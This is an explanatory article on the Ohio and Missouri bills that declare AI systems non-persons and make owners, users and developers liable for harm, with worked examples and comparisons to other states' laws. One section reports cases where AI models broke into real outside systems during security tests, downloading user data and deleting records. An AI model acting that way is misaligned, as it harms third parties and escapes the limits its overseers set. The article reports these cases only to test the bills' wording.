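# Human responsibility clauses in the Ohio and Missouri bills declaring AI non-persons

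## Who proposed the bills, and what are they meant to prevent?

Ohio's House Bill 469 and Missouri's House Bill 1462, both from 2025, are nearly identical. They would declare artificial intelligence (AI) systems non-sentient and bar them from legal personhood. The people and organisations that own, use or build an AI system would be responsible for the harm it causes, and the system itself could not be held responsible. Neither bill had become law by November 2026. Ohio still had no substantial AI regulation at that point, according to *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026).

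### Some legal terms

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, which includes being able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Every human being has it. Corporations have it too, because legislatures found it useful for a business with many investors to own property and owe debts in its own name. Since a corporation has no mind, personhood does not depend on consciousness. Personhood matters to an injured person because usually only a legal person can be sued.

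The injured person also needs a ground for the claim, usually negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. A delivery firm is negligent if it sends out a van with worn brakes, but usually not if a well-kept van fails for a reason no mechanic could have found. Negligence can be similarly hard to show when software learns from data, since a company may take every normal precaution and still not foresee what its system does.

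Under strict liability, people are liable for harm they cause even if they were careful. A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite, for example, must pay for any neighbours' windows the blast breaks. Product liability law holds makers and sellers liable for harm from defective design, manufacture or warnings. Whether the claimant must also prove carelessness depends on the state and the kind of defect.

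When a court finds a company liable, its shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested, and creditors cannot take the shareholders' houses or savings. In exceptional cases, typically where the owners have abused the company's separate legal status, a court disregards that protection and makes the owners or the parent company pay. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil.

### From Missouri to Ohio

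Rep. Phil Amato, whose district lies in Jefferson County, introduced Missouri's 2025 bill on 25 February that year, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 1462* (2025). *Arnold state legislator files bill to establish AI guardrails*, in the local newspaper My Leader Paper, gives Amato's account of how the text was written. He said he met a retired professor by chance at a lunch after a funeral. The professor had taught AI and computer science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and later started AI companies. He volunteered to write rules for AI systems and first tried to define what AI could do. Amato wanted something simpler that colleagues who had not grown up with computers could follow, so the professor instead listed what AI could not do: marry, sit on a board or be anyone's boss. After that, Amato said, "it basically wrote itself". The newspaper does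 not name the professor. Amato was describing the version he refiled in December 2025, but it opens with the same title and definitions as the February bill, so his account very probably applies to both.

Rep. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican from Licking County who chairs the Ohio House Technology and Innovation Committee, introduced the Ohio bill on 23 September 2025. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* follows Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1462* provision by provision, in the same order, and many sentences match almost word for word. Ohio's drafters rewrote a few passages, most heavily the one on piercing the corporate veil. Both bills define "emergent properties" as behaviours of an AI system that its creators did not specifically program, but the term appears nowhere else in either bill. Strohacker (2025) pointed this out about the Ohio bill in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*,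 written for Ohio's Legislative Service Commission. The shared definition is good evidence that the texts have a common source, since two drafters working independently would be unlikely to produce the same unused definition.

The source of the bills' shared wording is unknown, and no common drafter or model text has come to light. Wiley reports in *New Ohio Bill Declares AI Can't Tie the Knot* that Claggett cited the Missouri proposal and a 2024 Utah law against AI personhood as influences. Borrowing from Missouri is therefore the most likely explanation, but the report is second-hand and does not identify who borrowed the wording.

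Four Missouri legislators filed successor bills for the 2026 session, all titled the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act": Rep. Scott Miller (*House Bill No. 1746*), Amato (*House Bill No. 1769*), Sen. Mike Moon (*Senate Bill No. 859*) and Sen. Joe Nicola (*Senate Bill No. 1474*). Amato had asked Miller, who has worked as a computer consultant, to file the same text so that both could present it to the committee.

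### The liability shield

Supporters of the bills fear that companies will put AI systems between themselves and the people they injure. In its full form the fear has four steps:

1. A legislature or a court gives an AI system legal standing of its own, as legislatures once did for corporations.
2. The system causes harm, for example by losing a customer's savings in reckless trades. The company that deployed it argues that the system is a separate legal person and made the decision itself.
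3. The court agrees and gives judgment against the system alone.
4. The system owns nothing and carries no insurance. The victim holds a judgment that nobody will pay, and the company keeps its profits.

Business owners can already do something similar by running a risky activity through a subsidiary with almost no money in it. In the worst cases, courts pierce the corporate veil and hold the owner liable, which helps explain why both AI bills contain a clause on company structure.

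Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the scholarly version of the argument in a 2017 article, *Of, for, and by the people*, responding to an idea then under discussion in the European Union. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good the damage they cause. The Parliament was worried that a robot that learns for itself might do harm that the law could not trace to any particular human's mistake. It listed electronic personhood among several options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

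Bryson and her co-authors accept that legislators could make AI a legal person, because legal personhood is a legal fiction that they can extend to whatever they choose. They object to the consequences. People could use an electronic person to escape liability for their own conduct, and the electronic person could violate other people's rights with no effective way for anyone to hold it to account. They judge the moral interests that AI personhood might protect too precarious to outweigh these risks. Much of their case rests on earlier legal fictions of personhood that led to abuse or incoherence.

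The argument assumes that the AI system has no money, but a legislature could make insurance or a minimum fund a condition of legal standing, and the victim would then be paid. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Claggett wants to stop developers using AI as a liability shield, but imagines a system that controls several million dollars in Bitcoin and whose maker is anonymous or dead. Nobody could sue that system under the Ohio bill, so the victim would recover nothing even though the system had money. The bill does attribute all assets associated with an AI system to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so a court could probably reach the money if it could find such a person. The objection therefore holds for systems with no identifiable human behind them, which are very different from the companies that the supporters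 talk about.

Those supporters seldom describe all four steps. They mostly describe a shorter version, in which the AI system never becomes a legal person and the company simply says that the software acted on its own, so no human was at fault. In Evans (2025), *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said a corporation could deploy an AI system that causes financial or physical harm and then disclaim responsibility for what its "AI agent" did. He called this "a dangerous loophole" and said the bill's liability language closes it. Claggett gave Cleveland.com a similar reason for the bill, that companies or bad actors might "blame their AI programs instead of taking responsibility" (quoted in The Daily Dot's *Proposed Ohio law would block AI from doing this one very human*).

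In Missouri, Miller wants to rule out the excuse that "AI technology did it", in the words of Missourinet's *Missouri AI tech bill to separate man from machine* (2025). GovTech's *Missouri Lawmakers Consider Limits to AI Identity, Deepfakes* reports that Nicola told a Senate committee that state law would not let anyone say "It's the machine's fault". He added that defendants could not escape responsibility by pointing to a system's autonomy, its complexity or its "black box" algorithms, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. A Democrat in Kentucky, Rep. Adrielle Camuel, has raised the same concern about criminal liability. In September 2026 she proposed a law that would stop people from using AI as a shield from it, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

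The difference between the long and the short version matters for judging the bills. A ban on AI personhood blocks the long version at its first step. It does nothing about the short one, because a company that says "the software did it" is not asking a court to treat the software as a person. Only the responsibility clause, which names the humans and organisations that must answer, reaches that excuse. (Whether a court would accept the excuse under existing law is a separate question.)

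Even when a law names a responsible party, the victim still has facts to prove. John Crisp, an information security officer who founded the Toledo company FalconForge AI, addressed this problem when he testified for the Ohio bill on 4 November 2025. According to The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025), he asked for mandatory audit trails that show which human made which decision, when, and on what data. A deployer who claimed that the AI alone was responsible would then have to explain away those records. Crisp also wanted standards to keep an AI system's reasoning readable by humans, which he said his own company's systems already meet. His proposal addresses a real difficulty in suing over opaque software, but the Ohio bill as introduced does not require such records. It provides only that regular evaluations or risk assessments "may be required".

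### What AI is, and who pays

Claggett bases his case for the bill on theology as much as on tort law. He told Evans that a synthetic intelligence, however well developed, differs fundamentally from the "imago dei" nature of human beings, a phrase that refers to the belief that God made humans in his own image. He said a donkey that could speak would still not be a human. He then turned directly to the courts, which he wants to be able to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

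The Freedom Principle, a Missouri advocacy group, made the same argument in secular language. In written testimony for the February 2026 hearing on the House bills, its president, Byron Keelin, wrote that "only living individuals possess inherent dignity, consciousness, and autonomy" and that artificial systems must never equal or replace human beings in law (Missouri House of Representatives, *Witness Appearance Form*, 2026). He also praised the bill for preventing people from shifting blame onto non-sentient machines.

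This testimony combines a moral claim, that AI systems are not the kind of thing humans are and the law should say so, with a practical one, that a human or a company should pay when an AI system does damage. Supporters base the practical claim on the moral one, arguing that something that is not a moral agent cannot be at fault. But the practical claim does not depend on the moral one. Employers generally pay for injuries their employees cause on the job, even though employees are conscious and are legal persons, and owners pay for their dogs' bites even though dogs are sentient. A legislature could likewise make deployers liable for damage their AI systems cause without deciding what, if anything, those systems feel.

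The moral claim also doesn't settle who can be a legal person, as corporations show. Utah's law bars legal personhood for AI along with bodies of water, land and plants, according to Fox News, and applying that rule doesn't require a theory of consciousness. The Ohio bill goes further by declaring AI non-sentient. Writing for News From The States, the directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, which studies how technology affects ideas of personhood, objected that the bill would rule on the metaphysical question of whether beings of metal and silicon can have feelings. Their objection has force against the declaration, but a legislator who shared their doubts could strike it and keep the responsibility clause.

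Some of the sponsors' reasons have little to do with liability. Claggett told reporters in February 2026 that the Ohio bill was more about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions, as WYSU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026) reports. He defends the much-mocked ban on marrying an AI system on similar grounds, because a spouse can acquire power over another person's money and medical care. Moon said in KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) that he had tried an AI companion called Pi and found that it never told him he was wrong. He wanted guidelines in place while the technology expands. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' official hearing summary, *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, supporters wanted to keep AI from being taken for a person, said AI-made content is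 easy to mistake for something real, and saw a need to act early. The summary does not mention the liability shield, which several supporters raised in writing.

Supporters agree that the AI system should not be held responsible, but they differ over who should be. Steinhauser focuses on the corporation that deploys an AI agent. Elizabeth Kayser, an attorney and registered lobbyist who testified for the Missouri bills, wrote that liability "lands squarely on the developer and deployer". Claggett is more protective of developers. He told Evans that if a company's software is correct, "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software".

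## Who would be liable when an AI system causes harm?

Both bills put responsibility first on whoever owns or uses an AI system. Developers and manufacturers are liable mainly for defects, and parent companies are liable only if a court pierces the corporate veil. These provisions are in sections 1357.06 to 1357.12 of the Ohio bill and section 1.2045, subsections 8 to 14, of the Missouri bill.

| Provision | Ohio | Missouri | Whom it concerns |
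|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for harm | 1357.06(A) | 8 | Owners and users |
| Liability for defects | 1357.06(B) | 8 | Developers and manufacturers |
| Duty of oversight | 1357.07 | 9 | Owners |
| AI cannot bear liability | 1357.08 | 10 | Anyone in a dispute over AI harm |
| Safety mechanisms | 1357.09 | 11 | Developers, manufacturers and owners |
| Safety labels | 1357.10 | 12 | Owners and developers |
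| Piercing the corporate veil | 1357.11 | 13 | Parent companies, controlling entities and "key stakeholders" |
| Incident reports | 1357.12 | 14 | Owners or developers |

Neither bill expressly creates a new right to sue, and neither sets damages or fines. An injured person would presumably bring an ordinary claim and use these provisions to support it. Missouri's bill would have covered systems developed, owned, deployed or operated on or after 28 August 2025. Ohio's bill has no such date.

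### Owners and users

The main clause is almost the same in both bills. It makes the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any direct or indirect harm from an AI system's operation, output or recommendation, even if somebody misused the system.

The bills do not define "responsibility". It could mean strict liability, since the clause covers any harm and has no exception for people who were careful. The advocacy group Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* reads the Ohio bill roughly this way. Ohio's Supreme Court has found strict liability in a statute before. In *Belvedere Condominium Unit Owners' Assn. v. R.E. Roark Cos., Inc.*, Justice Wright (1993) held that property developers who failed to give flat buyers the financial information the law required were liable without proof of fraud, reasoning that the legislature had wanted to protect unsophisticated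 buyers. But that statute had a section on damages, which the AI bills lack.

The next provision suggests that owners would not be liable for all harm regardless of fault. Under Ohio's section 1357.07 and Missouri's subsection 9, an owner's failure to supervise an AI system "may constitute negligence". A claimant would have little reason to prove negligence if owners had to pay for all harm anyway. Courts try not to read one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless, and Wright used that reasoning in the same opinion when he declined to impose a broader duty on the developers.

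There are two ways to reconcile the provisions. Strict liability might apply only to people who "directed or employed" the AI, while other owners, who had authority over the system but did not run it, would be liable only for careless supervision. Alternatively, the main clause might establish only who can be held responsible, and whether they must pay would depend on ordinary negligence law. The first reading fits the text better, but it would impose strict liability on almost everyone who uses AI software, and a judge might want clearer language before adopting it.

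The official commentary doesn't resolve this. In the Legislative Service Commission's analysis of the Ohio bill, Strohacker writes in the summary that the bill holds users "liable", but returns to "responsibility" in the detailed part. His colleague Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, expects the bill to clarify liability somewhat and so make cases easier for courts. That seems optimistic, because the first claimants would have to argue about whether carelessness matters. The same question is a core dispute in the wider debate over AI agents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

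The bills also have no rule for dividing a loss between an owner and a user, so courts would have to rely on existing law. The owner and the user may even be the same person, since "owner" includes anyone who "operates" an AI system, and a person typing requests into a chatbot arguably does that. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2307.22*, the judge or jury assigns each defendant a percentage of the wrongful conduct. A defendant with more than 50 per cent must pay the whole economic loss, such as medical bills and repairs, if the others cannot. Defendants with smaller percentages normally pay only their own share of the economic loss, and all defendants pay only their own share for pain and suffering. Missouri Statutes' *§ 537.067* makes a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault liable for the whole judgment. These rules are hard to apply alongside strict liability, because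 a defendant who did nothing wrong has no obvious percentage.

### Developers and manufacturers

A court may hold developers and manufacturers liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions "proximately causes" harm, meaning that the defect is closely enough connected to the harm for the law to assign liability. A developer is not liable just because a user or owner misuses the system or intentionally does wrong. The claimant must also prove negligence or a design defect. Claggett promised this protection to companies whose software is correct.

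The drafting leaves a gap where the instructions are the problem. Suppose a developer's manual fails to warn that a medical chatbot cannot calculate doses, and a nurse uses it for exactly that. If a court calls this misuse, faulty instructions are no longer enough, although the bills list them as a ground for liability one sentence earlier. The patient must show that the developer was careless or that the design itself was defective. (Whether software counts as a product at all under Ohio law is a separate problem.)

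A larger difficulty is that the definition of "owner" includes anyone who "creates" an AI system, so every developer is also an owner. Whether developers keep their protection depends on how a court reads the phrase "owner or user who directed or employed the AI". If "who directed or employed the AI" describes only the user, every owner is responsible for any harm, and developers lose their protection. If it describes owners too, a developer that sells its system and has no further part in running it stays protected. A court would probably choose the second reading, because it keeps the developer's protection meaningful and because both bills list developers and owners separately when they impose duties on both.

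That reading does little to protect a company that runs its own model and lets customers use it over the internet, because the company controls and operates the system and arguably "employs" it each time it answers a customer. The duty of oversight also applies to all owners. Read literally, it requires a programmer who creates a model and gives it away to supervise other people's copies, which the programmer cannot control. Axios notes that responsibility for an agent can be split between the model maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised it and the user, and that open-source models make responsibility even harder to divide. The bills' categories do not fit these roles neatly.

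### Oversight, blame and safety labels

Owners must maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or public safety. The bills do not define proper oversight. Under their wording, poor supervision only "may" constitute negligence, so a claimant who proves poor supervision has good evidence but does not automatically win.

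The bills differ on blaming the AI. Ohio's section 1357.08 voids "any attempt to hold an AI system liable", which claimants rarely have a reason to try, since they want a defendant with money. Missouri's subsection 10 voids "any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system", which is much closer to what worries the sponsors, people using the AI as an excuse. It also provides that AI cannot bear "fault", a word Ohio's version leaves out.

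The Missouri bill's bar on AI bearing fault should prevent a company from accepting a tenth of the blame and assigning the rest to its software, even though the word "solely" might seem to allow it. Ohio would probably reach the same result under Chapter 2307 of its Revised Code, which lets defendants argue that part of the wrongful conduct belongs to someone the claimant has not sued. That someone has to be a person, and the Ohio bill would keep AI systems from being persons.

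Neither version stops a company from arguing that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what its system did. The company can argue this without blaming the AI, because it is denying its own negligence. The argument would fail under strict liability but could succeed under a negligence rule. So the bills defeat the excuse "the software did it" only if "responsibility" means strict liability or the company was careless.

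Claimants also could not easily use the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' mistakes. According to the Ohio Revised Code, that liability is derivative, meaning that the employer is liable only because an employee or other agent committed a wrong for which that agent is liable. If an AI system cannot be liable, its actions cannot make an employer liable under this rule. A claimant would have to rely on the bill's own responsibility clause or show that some human was negligent.

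Both bills require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritise safety mechanisms, but neither names an agency to enforce this. Under both bills, calling a system "aligned" (roughly, built to pursue the goals its designers intend), "ethically trained" or "value locked" does not by itself reduce an owner's or developer's liability. A company could still rely on evidence that its safety measures worked.

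The sentence after the one on labels may matter more. It keeps owners responsible for "demonstrating adequate safety features and risk controls" in proportion to the harm their system could do. Normally the claimant must prove the defendant was careless. A court could read "demonstrating" as requiring owners to prove they were careful, which would help people who cannot see inside the software that injured them. But the bills do not mention the burden of proof here, and a court might treat the sentence as a general statement of duty.

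### Piercing the corporate veil

Ohio's courts already have a test for making shareholders or a parent company pay. In *Belvedere*, Wright required the claimant to prove three things:

1. The shareholder controlled the company so completely that it had no separate mind, will or existence.
2. The shareholder used that control to commit fraud or an illegal act against the claimant.
3. The claimant suffered injury or unjust loss as a result.

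The case concerned a one-sided lease at a Cincinnati apartment building. Ronald Roark controlled the company that held the lease, but the court found no evidence that he had used that control to defraud anyone, so he did not have to pay.

Chief Justice Moyer (2008), in *Dombroski v. WellPoint, Inc.*, widened the second requirement slightly, to "fraud, an illegal act, or a similarly unlawful act". Kimberly Dombroski, who was deaf, had sued her insurer and its parent company for bad faith after the insurer refused to pay for a second cochlear implant. The court accepted for the sake of argument that the parent had complete control of the insurer, but still dismissed the claim against the parent. It called insurer bad faith a "straightforward tort" and wanted to reserve piercing the corporate veil for extreme misconduct by shareholders. The Ohio Court of Appeals (2023) applied the same wording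 when it refused to make a businessman personally pay damages that his company owed.

Missouri's AI bill would allow courts to pierce the corporate veil after "significant harm" on any of three grounds. The first is that someone intentionally underfunded an AI-related subsidiary to evade paying damages. The second is that someone used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability. The third is that a parent company or key stakeholders directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield themselves behind layers of companies. None of these grounds requires fraud or complete control of the subsidiary.

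Ohio's bill has nearly the same three grounds but reverses the default. Parents, controlling entities and key stakeholders are not liable under the veil-piercing doctrine for violations of the AI chapter "unless" the claimant demonstrates one of the grounds. Strohacker also reads this as a restriction, writing that they "may only be held liable" if the claimant does so.

Proving a ground therefore removes a bar to the claim, but the text doesn't state that it is enough to win, so a court could also apply the *Belvedere* test. On that reading the Ohio clause hinders claimants, who would have to prove one of the grounds in addition to everything they must prove today. The extra burden might be small in practice, since many owners who abuse a company badly enough to meet the existing test would also fit one of the grounds. A court could instead infer that any ground is sufficient. That would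 help claimants a great deal, because they could then hold the parent liable for intentional underfunding without proving fraud or a similarly unlawful act. The literal wording favours the first reading, so Ohio's clause is more likely to hinder claimants than to help them.

A second paragraph in Ohio's section, however, says that exemptions from liability under corporate law "shall not be used as a mechanism to evade responsibility" for direct harm from AI, particularly where the conduct was reckless, negligent or deceptive. Missouri has a similar sentence. Read as broadly as possible, this language would remove shareholders' protection in ordinary negligence cases and make the three grounds redundant. A court would more likely limit it to deliberate evasion.

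"Key stakeholders" is another undefined term and could include founders, lenders or large investors. Existing Ohio law is much narrower. In *Minno v. Pro-Fab, Inc.* (2009), Justice Cupp noted that the shareholder in *Belvedere* and the parent in *Dombroski* had each held more than half of the voting stock, and refused to extend veil piercing to a company that owned no part of the one at fault. An injured ironworker therefore could not reach the insurance of his employer's sister company, even though the two companies shared owners, officers and an address.

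### A $200,000 example

Suppose a restaurant rents space in a shared cold store and asks an AI agent to cut its electricity bill. Overnight the agent switches off a freezer, and a fish wholesaler loses stock worth $200,000. The company that runs the agent has $20,000 in the bank and no insurance, and a wealthy parent company owns all of its shares. An unrelated developer designed the agent.

In the first scenario, the courts apply a negligence rule. The jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the subsidiary for letting the agent control every freezer in the building, 25 per cent to the developer for a design that let the agent shut off equipment without confirmation, and 15 per cent to the restaurant for ignoring a warning on its screen.

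| Party | Share of fault | Owes the wholesaler | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant (user) | 15% | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Subsidiary (owner) | 60% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Developer | 25% | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The amounts owed overlap because the subsidiary is liable for the whole loss under either state's rules, while the others are liable only for their shares. The wholesaler collects $100,000 and is still $100,000 short. If the wholesaler could not prove that the design was defective or negligent, the developer would pay nothing, unless a court treated it as an owner that had employed the agent. Without the developer, the fault would be split 80 to 20 between the subsidiary and the restaurant, and the wholesaler would collect only $60,000.

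Under strict liability, the restaurant would be liable even if it had seen no warning and had not been careless. The Ohio and Missouri bills include no method for calculating how much it should pay for having asked for lower electricity costs.

Only the parent could pay the missing $100,000. If the parent's finance director had suggested in an email keeping the subsidiary short of cash in case the agent damaged something, that email would be strong evidence of the first ground in Missouri. If the court regards $200,000 as significant harm, it may order the parent to pay the rest, though the word "may" leaves it free to refuse.

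In Ohio, the same email removes the statutory bar. If the wholesaler must also satisfy *Belvedere* and *Dombroski*, the claim probably fails, leaving the wholesaler $100,000 short, because running a freezer carelessly is an ordinary tort and underfunding a subsidiary is not obviously fraud or a similarly unlawful act. If the court treats the email as sufficient, the wholesaler recovers everything. Without the email, thin funding alone would not satisfy the first ground in either bill, since a new business may have little money.

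The wholesaler might do better to sue the parent directly than to try to pierce the corporate veil. If the parent's own staff decided which freezers the agent could switch off, the parent exercised authority over the AI system and is itself an "owner". Ohio's restriction applies only to veil-piercing, so it would not protect a parent that is liable in its own right.

### Harm that nobody directed

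The freezer case at least begins with a user's instruction. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and in one case a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An outside partner, which Anthropic had identified in July as the company Irregular, had built all the tests.

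Neither bill was law, but the incidents are a useful test of the wording. Nobody told the models to attack those particular companies, but that would not necessarily defeat a claim. The responsibility clause applies to whoever "directed or employed the AI", so a claimant need not show that anyone directed the harm. Anthropic created the models and was using them, so it would very probably count as an owner that employed them. Irregular might also count if running the test environment amounts to controlling or operating the AI. The bills would leave a court to divide the loss between Anthropic and Irregular.

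Under a negligence rule, the claimant would point to the open internet connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and isolation is an obvious safeguard when a model's task is to break into computers. The company could reply that its pre-release testing had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. That reply would be stronger if every safeguard had worked as planned and the system had still done something its makers had not anticipated.

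Both bills define "emergent properties", a term that describes almost exactly this kind of behaviour, but neither uses the term after defining it. One more sentence could have settled whether owners are liable for harm from emergent properties that no one could foresee. Without it, the hardest cases depend on how a court interprets "responsibility".

The bills require owners or developers to promptly report incidents that cause significant bodily harm, death or major property damage, and to cooperate with any investigation. Stolen data and deleted records may not qualify as major property damage, so incidents involving them might go unreported. The bills also do not specify which authorities should receive a report, how soon it is due, or what happens to a company that never sends one.

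## Would the clauses change the law that already applies?

No American state treats an AI system as a person who can be sued, so anyone harmed by one must already seek compensation from a human or an organisation. The Ohio and Missouri bills matter only if they make it harder for that human or organisation to avoid liability, or if they create claims that existing law does not allow.

### Has anyone escaped liability by blaming an AI?

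The clauses apparently would not change existing law. In June 2025, California legislators considered a bill on the excuse that an AI is responsible for its own actions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no example of a defendant who had used this excuse successfully, and describes one attempt, from Canada. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. According to a BBC report that the committee quotes, the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

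In February 2024 Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. A Canadian small-claims decision does not bind courts in Ohio or Missouri, and it offers little guidance on cases where an AI agent does something its owner could not have foreseen. But the reasoning would apply easily to any American company whose chatbot misinforms a customer.

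The excuse would also conflict with Ohio's existing rules for dividing fault, under which only a "person" can receive a share. In the Ohio Revised Code, that word covers individuals, organisations such as corporations, and public bodies, but not software. A defendant who blames someone outside the lawsuit, which lawyers call the empty-chair defence, also needs evidence. In a negligence case, the defendant must show that the absent party breached a duty to the claimant, as the National Law Review explains in its discussion of *Fairrow v. OhioHealth Corporation*, a 2020 appeal. An AI system owes nobody a legal duty. The jury in the freezer example therefore could not assign a tenth of the blame to the agent, even if the Ohio bill never passed.

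The requirement of a "person" is a greater obstacle to assigning fault to an AI system than the Ohio bill's clause that an AI system cannot bear liability. The law firm Frantz Ward's *Is That Seat Taken?* (2019) notes that dividing fault becomes more complicated when the absent party is legally immune. If an AI system's inability to be liable were the only obstacle, a defendant could compare the system to an immune party and still ask the jury to give it a share of the fault.

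Riley McEvoy wrote to the Missouri House of Representatives in February 2026 to welcome AI regulation, but worried that the bill dealt with "problems that haven't come up". The Organization for Social Media Safety, a sponsor of the California bill, argued that legislators could not wait decades while social media companies tested the theory that autonomous AI, and not the company, was responsible. That is a good reason to pass a short clause barring the excuse, since the clause would have little downside and could save some victims a long argument, but it does not justify new rules on oversight or corporate structure.

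### Liability rules and personhood bans

California passed such a clause. Its Assembly gave final approval by 78 votes to 0, and the bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law does not address whether an AI system could be a person.

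TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill, fearing that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that defendants could still present such evidence. The enacted law expressly protects evidence on all three subjects. The committee's summary of the earlier version mentions no such protection, so legislators very probably added it in response to the objection.

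The California law is narrow. A supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that the bill would not make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A company can still deny its own negligence under the California law, as it could under Missouri's bar on shifting blame "solely onto an AI system".

Utah passed two laws in 2024. Under one, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. The other bars AI personhood, as an Idaho law has done since 2022. James reports that Camuel's September 2026 proposal in Kentucky would ban AI personhood and also bar the use of AI as a shield from criminal liability.

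| Law or proposal | Status | Bars AI personhood | Bars blaming the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Law | No | Yes, in civil cases over harm |
| Utah, generative AI, 2024 | Law | No | Yes, in consumer protection cases |
| Utah, personhood, 2024 | Law | Yes | No |
| Idaho, 2022 | Law | Yes | No |
| Missouri, 2025 | Bill | Yes | Yes |
| Ohio, 2025 | Bill | Yes | Only indirectly, by naming who is responsible |
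| Kentucky, 2026 | Proposal | Yes | Yes, in criminal cases |

A legislature can therefore pass a liability rule without a personhood ban, or a ban without a liability rule.

### Does product liability law already cover software?

The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* (2025) lists David Edmonson of TechNet as the only opponent among the witnesses at the Ohio bill's three hearings that autumn. Evans reports that TechNet argued product liability law already covers negligent or defective design, so separate rules for AI would only add uncertainty and litigation risk. TechNet called the liability provisions "an existential risk" for developers. But Cory Scott, who heads the Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection at Cleveland State University, testified at the same hearing that product liability law generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible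 personal property.

Scott is right about the wording of Ohio's statute. The Ohio Revised Code's *Product liability definitions* limits a "product" to an object, substance, mixture or raw material "that constitutes tangible personal property". A delivery robot qualifies, and a court would probably treat the software inside it as part of the robot. A chatbot on a website almost certainly does not qualify.

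A federal judge has read the definition the same way. Edward Deditch sued Uber and Lyft over a 2019 motorway crash in which a driver switching between their apps hit the back of his car. He argued that the companies had a duty to make sure their apps did not distract drivers. Judge J. Philip Calabrese wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Certification of a Question of Law* (2025) that the definition, on its face, does not apply to a digital app. Lyft conceded the point because it helped its defence. Ohio's statute also abolishes common-law product liability claims, meaning those that judges developed without legislation. Lyft argued that this abolished Deditch's claim too, even though the statute gives him no replacement.

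If Lyft is correct, a person injured by badly designed software in Ohio may have no design claim against its maker. Calabrese thought the statute's text did not appear to go that far, but he found its history and structure less clear. He knew of no Ohio decision that answered the question for apps, computer code or websites, so he referred it to the Ohio Supreme Court. The court voted 4 to 3 on 21 January 2026 not to answer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Split Ohio High Court Won’t Intervene in Uber, Lyft Lawsuit* (2026). The law firm Dechert (2025) expects the classification of apps to significantly affect future claims against developers.

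Here the Ohio bill could change existing law a great deal. Its clause on developers covers defects in an AI system, and its definition of AI begins with "any software". A developer could point to the phrase "consistent with principles of product liability" and argue that those principles exclude software. Under that reading the clause would cover almost nothing, so a court would more likely allow the claim. The clause also refers to "harm" without qualification, while the existing statute's definition of harm excludes purely financial loss. Developers would face claims that existing law may not allow, which makes TechNet's complaint about duplication weak in Ohio and its complaint about litigation risk stronger.

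### Open-source developers, satnavs and safety

Scott accepted that liability for software would be a "significant burden" for any software company. He thought it could be prohibitive for open-source developers, who publish their code for others to use and often earn nothing from it, and he asked legislators to exempt them. Legislators could copy a limit from Ohio's product liability statute, which covers only things made or supplied for trade and intended for sale or lease. The AI bill has no such limit. Adding it would protect volunteers, but it might also protect a large company that gives a model away for commercial reasons. Legislators could avoid this by exempting only developers who do not profit from the release. A business that used the free model would remain responsible as its owner.

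TechNet, Scott and the Consumer Choice Center all consider the definition of AI too broad. Scott said it would include spellcheck and GPS navigation, and the Consumer Choice Center added trading bots and programs that approve loans. The text supports them because it covers software that simulates problem solving by "rules-based logic". California's definition is narrower because it requires a system that can infer from its input how to generate an output, which arguably excludes software that only follows fixed rules. Claggett told Evans he planned to tighten the Ohio definition.

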